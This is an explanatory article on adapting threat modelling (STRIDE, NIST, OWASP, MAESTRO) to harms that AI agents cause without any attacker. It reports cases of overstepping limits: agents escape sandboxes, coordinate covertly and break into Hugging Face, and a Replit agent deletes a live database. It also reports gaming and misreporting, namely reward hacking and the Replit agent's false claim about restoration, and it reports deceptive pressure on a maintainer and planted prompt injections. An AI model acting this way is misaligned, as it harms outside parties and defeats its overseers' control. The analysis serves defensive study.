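# Threat modelling for AI harms that nobody intended

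## How threat modelling works and why it assumes an attacker

Threat modelling is a way to plan a system's defences. A team describes the system, works out what could go wrong and how, and decides what to do about each problem, ideally before anyone has written the code. The resulting structured account is called a threat model. The method comes from software security, and most versions of it assume an adversary, meaning a person or group that deliberately tries to make a system do harm.

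The assumption of an attacker fits AI agents badly. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as code, accounts and websites. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages, delegate work or share resources. Agents can cause harm that no adversary wanted and no instruction called for, through the means they choose or the way they interact. A security team that only asks who might attack will tend to miss this kind of harm, and people disagree about what the team should do instead. Much of that disagreement depends on details of the standard method.

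### The usual procedure

Practitioners often reduce the job to four questions, which ask what the team is building, what could go wrong with it, how the team will respond, and whether the team did the analysis well enough. In MDN's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools*, a guide for web developers, "What can go wrong" is the key one. For an online shop, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Draw the system. The team makes a data-flow diagram, which shows the people and outside companies involved, the programs that process data, the places that store it, and an arrow for every movement of data between them. The shop has a customer's browser, a web server, an order database and a payment company.
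2. Mark the trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a line across which one side has no good reason to believe the other. The arrow from the browser to the server crosses one, because a customer can make a browser send anything at all.
3. List the threats at each boundary. A customer could change the price in an order before it reaches the server. Someone on the same network could read a card number on its way.
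4. Choose controls. The server looks up the price in its own database and ignores the one in the order. The shop encrypts the connection. If a threat seems too minor to bother with, the team writes that down and accepts it.

Software can do some of this. Engineers draw the diagram in the program described in Microsoft's *Threat modeling tool*, and the program lists candidate threats with ways to reduce each. Thinking of the threats unaided is much harder. Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007) says the company used to ask its engineers to brainstorm threats, and found that this "works a lot better with some structure". It gave them a list of six categories called STRIDE.

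### STRIDE and the MITRE catalogues

STRIDE comes from "The threats to our products", an April 1999 Microsoft paper by Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, cited in Wikipedia's *STRIDE (security)*. Microsoft was struggling with security problems in its products at the time, and *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a University of Wisconsin course chapter, presents threat modelling as a core part of the company's response. Each STRIDE category pairs a threat with a property that a secure system should have. The descriptions below are condensed from Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool threats*.

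| Threat | Property at stake | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Using another person's identity, such as a stolen username and password |
| Tampering | Integrity | Maliciously changing data, in storage or in transit |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to people who should not have it |
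| Denial of service | Availability | Making a service unavailable to its valid users |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining access rights beyond those granted |

The middle column is neutral about causes, since data can lose its integrity through a burglar, a bug or a tired employee. The outer columns imply an attacker. Microsoft defines tampering as "malicious modification" and spoofing as "illegally accessing" someone's credentials, and two of its three sample questions are about what an attacker can change or read. The third, about what happens if access to the user profile database is denied, doesn't mention an attacker, and under denial of service Microsoft adds that teams should guard against some of these threats for the sake of reliability alone. A team could therefore use STRIDE to think about accidents, but the wording does little to encourage it.

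Besides a list of categories, teams check systems against threat catalogues, which are published lists of known kinds of threat. Two of the best known, ATT&CK and ATLAS, come from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes ATT&CK as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques drawn from real-world observations. A tactic is an adversary's goal at one stage of an intrusion, such as getting a first foothold in a network, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as sending an employee a fake login page. ATLAS follows the same model for systems that contain AI. MITRE draws its entries from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams, who attack a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses.

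In May 2026 Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, still introduced ATLAS through the need to understand how adversaries may "target, abuse, manipulate, or exploit" AI systems. That is a sensible scope for a catalogue of attacks. It does mean that a harm without an adversary has no obvious entry to go under, however often it happens. (The lists for agents from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used rankings of software risks, reach somewhat further.)

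### Older guidance had already counted accidents

None of this was forced on the field. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had a broader scheme years before anyone deployed AI agents. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), known as SP 800-30 Rev. 1, treats a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through an information system, by way of unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or denial of service. No adversary appears in the definition. NIST then sorts the sources of threats into four types:

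- *Adversarial* sources are people, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on computers and data.
- *Accidental* sources are "erroneous actions taken by individuals" in the course of their everyday work.
- *Structural* sources are failures of equipment, software or environmental controls such as cooling, because of ageing, exhausted resources or other conditions outside the expected range.
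- *Environmental* sources are natural disasters, and failures of infrastructure that the organisation does not control.

One event can have several possible sources. NIST gives the example of a server that goes offline, which could be caused by a denial-of-service attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. The source may not matter to someone who only wants the server back, but it matters for preventing another outage.

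Even so, the guide covers adversaries in far more detail. An assessor rates an adversary on three separate scales, for capability, intent and targeting, while the other three types share a single scale for how widely the effects spread. The assessor also uses those three characteristics to estimate likelihood for an adversary. For everything else, NIST recommends historical evidence, empirical data "or other factors", which works well for floods and disk failures but much less well for a technology with a short history.

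An AI agent that does damage while working normally also fits awkwardly into NIST's four types. It is not an adversary, which NIST defines as an individual, group, organisation or government. It is hardly accidental either, because that type covers errors by individuals, such as users and administrators. The structural type is closest, but the agent's software has not aged, run out of memory or left its operating range. NIST could add a fifth type for this case, but a catalogue of attacks has no place for harm without an attacker.

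Like NIST, the *Taxonomy of Operational Cyber Security Risks* (2010), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, covers more than deliberate acts. It also includes inadvertent acts, inaction, technology failures, failed internal processes and external events.

Research on insider threats, meaning threats from people who already have legitimate access, changed in a similar way. In 2013 a team at the same institute defined the unintentional insider, and CERT Insider Threat Team's *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014) gives the revised definition. An unintentional insider is a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who has or had authorised access and who, by acting or failing to act without malicious intent, unwittingly causes harm or makes serious future harm much more likely. The definition can include people who knowingly break a rule. The team's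 example is a guard who knowingly skips the badge check, meaning no harm, and lets in someone who sets the building on fire.

MITRE's behavioural scientists objected to describing every insider who causes unintended harm as negligent, because the word implies blame and can make matters worse when an employer acts on it. MITRE's *Our Approach* distinguishes between negligent, mistaken and "outsmarted" insiders.

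### Why accidents dropped out of software threat models

Most software teams did not use the guidance, even though it existed. The evidence on why is piecemeal, and part of the explanation is inference.

The neglect of non-adversarial threats is fairly well attested. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* says that "Threat modeling has always focused on motivated adversaries". *What Threats Should Be Considered*, by KirkpatrickPrice, an audit firm that uses NIST's four types of threat, reports that most of the organisations the firm works with do not start from all the possible sources, and that they most commonly catch adversarial threats. This is one firm's impression of its clients rather than a survey, but those clients did have a risk assessment to show an auditor.

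Threat modelling assumes an attacker partly because of where its data comes from. Organisations exchange what they learn about threats as cyber threat intelligence, which is primarily used to share an adversary's activities, according to *Evaluation of Comprehensive Taxonomies for Information Technology Threats*. The common vocabularies developed around that use. There was no comparable supply of reports about accidents. The CERT Insider Threat Team found that incidents with unintentional insiders had gone "mostly unreported", that organisations were reluctant to disclose them, and that existing reports often lacked enough detail to show causes. It proposed a confidential database of near misses, like those that hospitals and manufacturers keep. Even the team's 2014 report on unintentional insiders concentrates on cases that involved an attacker, the 44 out of 110 in which an outsider had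 tricked the insider by phishing or similar means.

The other cause, probably the bigger one, is a division of labour that used to make sense. Conventional software does what its code tells it to do. If it does damage without an attacker, somebody made an error in the code or the configuration, and companies already had testers, code reviewers and reliability engineers to find such errors. The security team could leave accidents to them and concentrate on people who were trying to get in. Thomas Squeo, a technology chief at the consultancy Thoughtworks, says in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI and the risks of unpredictable autonomy* that traditional threat modelling often assumes software will behave predictably, following rules in its code, and that failures will come from coding or configuration errors. Microsoft and Thoughtworks both sell help with AI systems, so they have some interest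 in declaring the old methods outdated, but any programmer would recognise this description.

The premise that harm comes from either faulty code or an intruder fails for AI agents, which can do damage without either. Neither the testers, who look for faults, nor the security team, which keeps intruders out, is then responsible for preventing the harm.

### The deleted backups: a hypothetical example

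As a running example, suppose a company runs three agents. A planner breaks a task into steps, an executor carries them out, and a verifier checks the result against the goal. The executor has a cloud account with permission to delete stored files. The company is the operator, the organisation that runs the agents and sets their task and permissions. It tells them to cut storage costs by 20%. Backups are bulky and almost nobody reads them, so the executor deletes them. The verifier approves because costs fell, and the company discovers the loss only when it needs to restore something.

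As with NIST's server, the same loss could have come about in other ways, and four cases are worth keeping apart:

- *An attack.* Someone hides an instruction to delete the backups in a file that the executor reads, and the executor follows it. Security people call this prompt injection. An adversary wanted the harm.
- *Careless use.* An employee tells the executor to empty a certain folder and forgets that the backups are in it. The executor does exactly what the employee asked.
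- *A plain fault.* A clean-up script should delete files more than seven years old, but it misreads the dates and deletes everything. A programmer can find the mistake and correct it.
- *An uninstructed action by a working agent.* This is the original story. An uninstructed action is one that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take. The company asked for a saving and never mentioned the backups, the software ran without errors, and the executor arrived at the deletion as a means to the saving.

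The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. No list of everything an agent must not do can be complete, and nobody who hires a contractor to save on storage thinks to tell them not to destroy the archive, but one could still call the company careless for not telling the agents to leave the backups alone. The executor's choice can also reasonably be called a fault in the model, though it is a different kind of fault from the misread dates. There is no line of code to correct, and the same agents might do the job properly on another run because, as Microsoft notes, the same input can produce different outputs.

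People who write about AI risk often merge these cases. Squeo's list of threats has an entry for "unsafe autonomy" that covers poorly specified goals, emergent misbehaviour and exploitation, so an accident and an attack share one heading. Microsoft wants threat models to cover accidents as well as adversaries, yet the three common patterns it gives are users who overestimate a system, users who apply it outside its purpose and users who rely on it too much. All three are closer to careless use. The deletion of the backups needs no user mistake beyond a short instruction. (US agencies have a term for the serious cases, in which an uninstructed action compromises the operator's limits or human oversight: control incidents.)

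The deletion is also emergent behaviour, which here means behaviour that nobody specified and that arises from an agent's pursuit of its task or from interaction between components. The executor came to the deletion by pursuing its task. The approval came from an interaction, because the verifier's test covered only costs, which is harmless until another component finds a destructive way to pass it.

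Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva use the word "emergence" more narrowly in an essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They loosely define it as the way a system can have behaviours and capabilities that are qualitatively different from those of its parts, as an ant colony's are from a single ant's. By that standard the executor's choice alone would not count. They note that emergent properties are often welcome, for instance if interacting agents became better at spotting malware, but stress that interacting agents can also do harm without any malicious use. As a precedent, they cite the flash crash of 2010, when high-frequency trading programs reacted to one another and contributed to a 15-minute crash in the US stock market, which the essay says cost about $1 trillion.

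### What STRIDE finds in the example, and what it misses

A team that modelled the three agents before switching them on would draw the operator, the planner, the executor, the verifier, the cloud storage and the monthly bill. Arrows would carry the task to the planner, the plan to the executor, commands to the storage, the bill to the verifier and the approval back to the operator. The clearest trust boundaries lie between the company and the cloud provider, and between the agents and any stored file that an outsider may have written. A careful team would also draw one around each agent. STRIDE then leads to questions like these:

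| Category | A question it raises | What happened in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Could an outsider pose as the planner and send the executor a plan? | The real planner sent the plan |
| Tampering | Could someone alter the plan, or the bill that the verifier reads? | Both were genuine; the executor destroyed data, with permission and without malice |
| Repudiation | Could someone order a deletion and later deny it? | Nobody denied anything |
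| Information disclosure | Could the executor expose customers' files while it looks for savings? | No file left the company |
| Denial of service | Could someone make the stored data unavailable? | The live service kept running; only a restore would fail |
| Elevation of privilege | Could the executor gain rights that the operator never granted? | It already had the right to delete |

The company should answer all of these questions, and two come close to the actual loss. Tampering concerns damage to data, and denial of service concerns data that people cannot get at when they need it. An analyst who focused on those harms, whatever their cause, might well ask what happens if the backups disappear. But Microsoft describes both as malicious acts, so an analyst who followed its wording would look for an outsider to blame, find the boundaries well guarded and move on.

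No STRIDE category leads the team to ask what the verifier's test leaves out, or what happens if all three agents do their jobs as designed. Microsoft suggests a question that would work better, "What actions should this system never take?", but it isn't part of STRIDE. It comes from Microsoft's newer advice on AI, which is to start with what the team wants to protect.

The STRIDE exercise might still have saved the backups. Suppose the team asked what a thief could do with the executor's credentials. He could delete the backups, so the team might keep a copy in a separate account that the executor cannot reach. That control works against both the thief and the executor, although nobody on the team foresaw what the executor would do. It works because the task does not require access to every copy. But the executor does need permission to delete some files, since the obvious way to spend less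 on storage is to store less. Thinking about what an intruder would probably do is a poor way to choose those files. To choose them, the team has to ask which ways of saving 20% the company would refuse.

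## Recorded incidents in which no attacker was involved

The deleted backups are a fictional example, but agents have done comparable things in real life. The best-documented cases date from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents under test had acted against outside people and companies. All three were running cybersecurity tests, so the agents had been told to break into something, but nobody had told them to target those outsiders.

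In most of these tests, an agent has to break into a practice target and bring back a piece of data, called the "flag", as proof. To measure the most a model can do, the testers switch off the filters that stop the public version from hacking.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a given piece of software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. OpenAI meant the agents to have no contact with each other, but all the sandboxes could install software packages from the same internal server.

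According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on their tasks used that server to leave messages for one another, then exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. On 10 July an agent found working, publicly exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next three days, agents used these credentials and unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into the systems that serve its customers.

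Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and report that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the board. Of 533 agents already active there before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in.

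According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and stored files in someone's account at another service, which OpenAI does not name. OpenAI's own research systems were also harmed, though it reports no effect on its customers' data.

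Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would go through the record of their steps and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have handed in the flags they already had. Early accounts, including a July report in Fortune (2026), said the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test.

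A threat model built around valuable assets would probably not have predicted this break-in, since Hugging Face held nothing the agents needed. They broke in because they misunderstood how someone would grade their work.

The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they expected the research on cheating to be broadly useful, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. OpenAI describes how one agent paused over doing "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline.

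OpenAI names four patterns of behaviour that contributed:

- reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route that the task's designers did not intend;
- persistence on tasks that seem impossible;
- unauthorised communication;
- adopting goals from other agents.

The tasks played a large part in the second of these. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

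The behaviour had started about two months earlier, on more mundane tasks. During training in May, according to OpenAI's technical report, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open, and it tried to reach the internet through the package server. Four days later, another agent, which lacked a file from a protein database, left a note on the server to ask whether anyone had it. A third agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a site with no way to set the time, so it gave itself administrator rights over the machine and changed the time. Training rewarded that kind of success, which made it more likely to happen again.

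These three episodes resemble the deleted backups more than the attack on Hugging Face does. Nobody had asked the agents to hack anything. Each agent had a routine office task and no permitted way to finish it, so it looked for a way nobody had thought to rule out.

METR's ability to confirm all this was limited. The investigators spent six days on site, and nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators say that no unexplained redaction mattered to their conclusions. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". Most importantly for the question of cause, their remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and the only evidence on that comes from OpenAI.

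### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI, the British government body that tests advanced models, had a case in which no agent needed to escape. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, although one agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort.

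AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but they crossed the boundary between the simulated network and real people. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also attempted prompt injection by planting hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them.

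AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, though a few actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. It adds that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on alert people rather than on any technical barrier.

AISI attributes the behaviour to the agent's persistence, the difficulty of the task, open internet access without purpose-built monitoring, and the lack of any specific instruction to avoid deceiving people. It also found that it had misconfigured the prompt in a number of runs, which led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could only solve the challenge by going beyond the intended scope. AISI says this error "does not fully explain" what happened, because in some runs an agent behaved the same way when it had all the instructions it needed for the intended solution.

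These runs are probably the best recorded evidence that an agent can act outside its permitted limits without being forced to. But there were only a few of them, and AISI could not yet say when the agent understood that its targets were real.

### Anthropic's incidents, and its change of mind

The question of what the agent understood matters even more in Anthropic's case. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports what it found in 141,006 test runs. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In fact a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the internet open. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag. Three models got into real companies' systems:

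- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs it attacked the real company. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to go further into its systems.
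- An internal research model could not reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In July Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, and an alignment failure is one in which the model itself behaves in ways its developer did not want. Anthropic argued that the models had been doing as they were told, based on a false but arguably reasonable belief about where they were. On this reading, the incidents are close to the careless use described in the backup example, with the addition of a fault in the network settings.

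Anthropic soon dropped that reading. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes the company's post of 31 August, which blamed both operational security and "two alignment issues". Anthropic then explained why in a fuller assessment. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record of its run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the history, were also much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. The model's belief that it was in a simulation therefore looks more like a rationalisation than an honest mistake.

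The results for the other two models were different. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model's decision to stop seemed encouraging in July but may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most of the re-runs.

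Anthropic now calls the two faults "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It has also added a fourth incident, which the first search missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found nothing else as severe. Anthropic still maintains that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

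Anthropic also concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they wrote. The same caution applies to some extent to the Hugging Face findings, because the explanation of the agents' motive draws on their written reasoning. But thousands of messages and the agents' actual projects support the same explanation.

### Cases with less detail, and one from ordinary business

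Other cases have been reported with much less explanation. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion column by an executive of the security company Mitiga, mentions several in passing, including breaches of three companies by Google's Gemini in May 2026. Other incidents affected US State Department forms and the online portal for Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. An Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to the police in Philadelphia. The Indian Express also counts Meta among four organisations whose disclosures had raised questions about agent testing by early August. Neither article gives the task or the cause in these cases, so the cases show that the problem extends beyond two developers but not much about why it occurs.

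*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports findings from AISI and a second testing firm. According to the article, the models sometimes succeeded in compromising outside systems.

The best-known case outside testing occurred in July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. Lemkin was using the agent to build an application, and had declared a freeze and told it to change nothing. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and a similar number of companies. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised to separate customers' test databases from their live ones.

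In this incident, no one had switched off safeguards for a hacking test, and no outsider's system was involved. Lemkin had told the agent to leave things alone, which the company in the backup example had not done, but the agent ignored him. Replit's remedy limited what the agent could reach, so it would protect a live database even if the agent kept ignoring instructions.

### How much the record can support

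Almost all the detailed evidence comes from hacking tests with reduced safeguards, which limits what anyone can infer about agents at work in a company. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of its former level when they ran with the harness and instructions of its commercial coding product. Anthropic also thinks the misbehaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. Both companies sell these models, but their point is fair. The evidence against it includes Replit's agent and the training episodes with the spreadsheet and the post, none of which began with an instruction to attack anything.

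Disclosure is also voluntary, so the record depends on who looked for incidents and who chose to publish them. Anthropic started its search only after OpenAI had gone public. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complains that Anthropic was unwilling to give members of Congress the information they had requested. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate root causes, including the training runs that may have reinforced the behaviour. Businesses that use agents have even less reason to publish their accidents, and the Replit case is public because an unhappy customer wrote about it. Researchers studying unintentional insiders met the same reluctance to disclose a decade earlier.

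The TechRadar column puts the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026 at roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions in training or testing, about half of which reached an outside party. The author's own tally suggests that the true number is over 80. The two figures need not conflict, because the total depends on whether the unit is an incident, a run, an action or an agent. AISI's case can be counted as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs. The attack on Hugging Face can be counted as one incident or about 700 misbehaving agents.

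None of these totals gives a rate. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's first six out of 141,006, because AISI had given its agents internet access, while Anthropic was searching for any run that might have obtained it.

### Misconfiguration or behaviour

Specialists disagree about what kind of failure these events were. The Indian Express quotes Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change, who sees the Hugging Face attack as more a misalignment problem than a security problem. It also cites a paper by Mihai Christodorescu of Google and colleagues, who treat agent security as a "systems problem" and say developers should build software on the assumption that the model can make mistakes or be manipulated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls the attack a reason to take loss of control seriously.

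The three main test cases differ in how well the agents were contained. Anthropic and its partner left a way out by accident, AISI provided one deliberately, and OpenAI had contained its agents, but not well enough. Misconfiguration therefore explains a good deal in Anthropic's case and much less in OpenAI's, where the agents had to find unknown flaws to get out.

All three cases also include tasks that agents could not complete as intended, or wrongly concluded that they could not. The tests included unsolved exercises at OpenAI, faulty prompts at AISI, and fictional targets at Anthropic that the models could not reach. Setting an impossible task is the tester's mistake, but a person given one would normally report that it couldn't be done, whereas these agents looked elsewhere for a solution. In most of the recorded incidents, neither cause was sufficient alone, and a team that plans for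 only one is assuming the other will never occur.

| Case | What is agreed | What is disputed or unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents escaped isolation, coordinated without permission and broke into Hugging Face; no person directed them to | Motive: OpenAI stresses the search for solutions, Wijk and colleagues the wish to understand the scorer. Main cause: observers disagree whether to call it misalignment, a systems problem or loss of control, and no outsider has checked the account of training |
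| AISI's tests, July 2026 | Internet access was deliberate; 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs; AISI found no real-world harm | How much the faulty prompts contributed, given similar behaviour in runs without the fault; when the agent understood that its targets were real |
| Anthropic's four incidents, January to July 2026 | The internet was open by mistake, the prompts said otherwise, and isolation would have prevented the harm | Main cause: Anthropic first blamed mainly the set-up, then Anthropic added biased reasoning and recklessness. Whether Mythos 5 really took its surroundings for a simulation |
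| Replit, July 2025 | The agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze | Whether the main fault was the agent's disregard of the freeze or its access to live data |

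## The first view: add emergent behaviour to the threat catalogues

Security teams already work from lists of known threats, so the least disruptive way to handle harm without an attacker is to add it to those lists. On this view, the rest of the procedure can stay the same, and teams have more entries to check.

One argument for adding emergent behaviour to the catalogues is that shared names help people compare cases. OpenAI and AISI both attributed their agents' behaviour partly to persistence, while Anthropic attributed its agents' behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. These descriptions may overlap a good deal, but without common terms it is hard to tell, or to count how often the same thing has happened. A catalogue also works as a checklist. Microsoft's engineers did better with STRIDE's six categories than with open brainstorming, and a team that has never run an agent has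 even less experience to draw on.

A list can also link threats to remedies. OWASP's *Resources Library* includes a crosswalk that maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in established security and compliance frameworks. An engineer who finds a relevant entry can cite the matching control instead of arguing for it from scratch.

### What OWASP's agent lists already cover

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) is a taxonomy of 17 numbered threats, each with a description and mitigations. A team finds the relevant ones by answering six questions: whether the agent works out its own steps, relies on stored memory, uses tools, depends on authentication, needs people to take part, and works with other agents.

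Fifteen of the 17 short descriptions concern an attack, or a malicious or compromised component. One exception is T8, which covers actions that nobody can trace because the records are poor. The other is T7, "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors", which OWASP says can arise "without direct malicious input" when an agent develops a harmful strategy for reaching its goal. T7 fits the case of the deleted backups well. Its mitigations include policy restrictions and human confirmation for high-risk actions. Either could have stopped the executor if somebody had classed deleting backups as high-risk beforehand.

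OWASP isn't consistent about T7, though. Its longer account of the threat opens with attackers who exploit prompt injection or a model's tendency to get round constraints, but none of the five scenarios that follow involves an attacker. In one, a stock-trading agent puts its profit targets ahead of the rules and makes unauthorised trades. In another, an agent falsely claims to have a vision impairment so that a person will solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots) for it. An analyst who read the description but not the scenarios might consider T7 dealt with once the company had a filter against prompt injection.

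The reverse happens with T5, cascading hallucinations. OWASP first explains it with an error nobody planted, in which an agent mistakes a suspicious payment for a legitimate one and other agents act on the mistake. But all four detailed scenarios for T5 start with an attacker planting an error.

### MAESTRO's layers

In April 2025 OWASP applied its taxonomy to systems of several agents, in OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025). The guide uses a method called MAESTRO, short for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, had introduced it two months earlier through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, because he thought that traditional methods did not always capture the complexities of agents. An analyst who uses MAESTRO goes through a system in seven layers:

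1. Foundation models, the AI models themselves.
2. Data operations, which covers whatever the agents read and store.
3. Agent frameworks, the software for building agents and connecting them.
4. Deployment and infrastructure, such as servers and cloud accounts.
5. Evaluation and observability, meaning tests, logs and monitoring.
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across the other layers.
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents deal with users, businesses and one another.

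The analyst then looks for threats that cross from one layer to another. MAESTRO also has four agentic risk factors, none of which requires an attacker: non-determinism (the same input can produce different behaviour), autonomy, identity management and communication between agents.

MAESTRO, which OWASP calls a comprehensive extension of STRIDE, divides the problem by parts of the system, whereas STRIDE divides it by kinds of violation, such as tampering. In the backup example, STRIDE never led the team to question the verifier's test. MAESTRO has a whole layer for evaluation, so an analyst who works through the layers will come to the verifier and have a reason to ask how it might go wrong. The deletion also makes sense as a cross-layer threat, because it involves three arrangements that are each fairly ordinary on their own: the framework gives the executor a bare target, the infrastructure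 lets it delete anything, and the evaluation layer checks only the bill.

But the layers only identify places to look, so someone who searches all seven for intruders will still miss the deletion, as they would with STRIDE. Some of the material on MAESTRO encourages this kind of search. *Overview*, the opening module of an independent playbook based on the OWASP guide, lists coordination failures among the known limits of multi-agent systems. Its examples include race conditions, in which the result depends on which agent acts first, and deadlocks, in which agents wait for one another indefinitely. The playbook says these failures matter for security because they become exploitable "when an adversary can influence timing or ordering". But a race condition between two agents could easily wreck a database without anyone influencing the timing or ordering.

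### Agent protocols

The emphasis on attackers is clearest in the treatment of protocols, the standard formats through which agents communicate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents exchange messages and tasks. In OWASP's taxonomy the entry for them, T16, has the title "Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse" and three scenarios:

- A malicious agent manipulates the step at which agents agree on permissions, so that it can approve sensitive actions such as deleting data.
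- An attacker forges or alters a tool's response and slips in false context.
- An attacker writes a misleading description of a tool, and another agent calls the tool under false assumptions.

OWASP recommends strong authentication between agents, checks on the data they exchange, encryption, logs of every message, and tight limits on what one agent may delegate to another. If the company in the backup example had taken the first four measures, the real planner would still have sent the real executor an unaltered, encrypted instruction to cut costs, and the executor would still have deleted the backups. Only the limits on delegation might have prevented this, if they had barred the planner from delegating deletion.

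Cloud Security Alliance's *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* raises the wider problem by asking how to prevent unintended consequences when several autonomous A2A agents interact. This is a good question for a checklist, but an entry with a mechanism and a control is more useful to an engineer.

The OWASP guide's worked cases cover an agent that processes expense claims, the agent framework ElizaOS, and MCP. *Case Studies*, from the same playbook as *Overview*, describes them as plausible scenarios, not accounts of specific incidents.

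### Seventeen further classes

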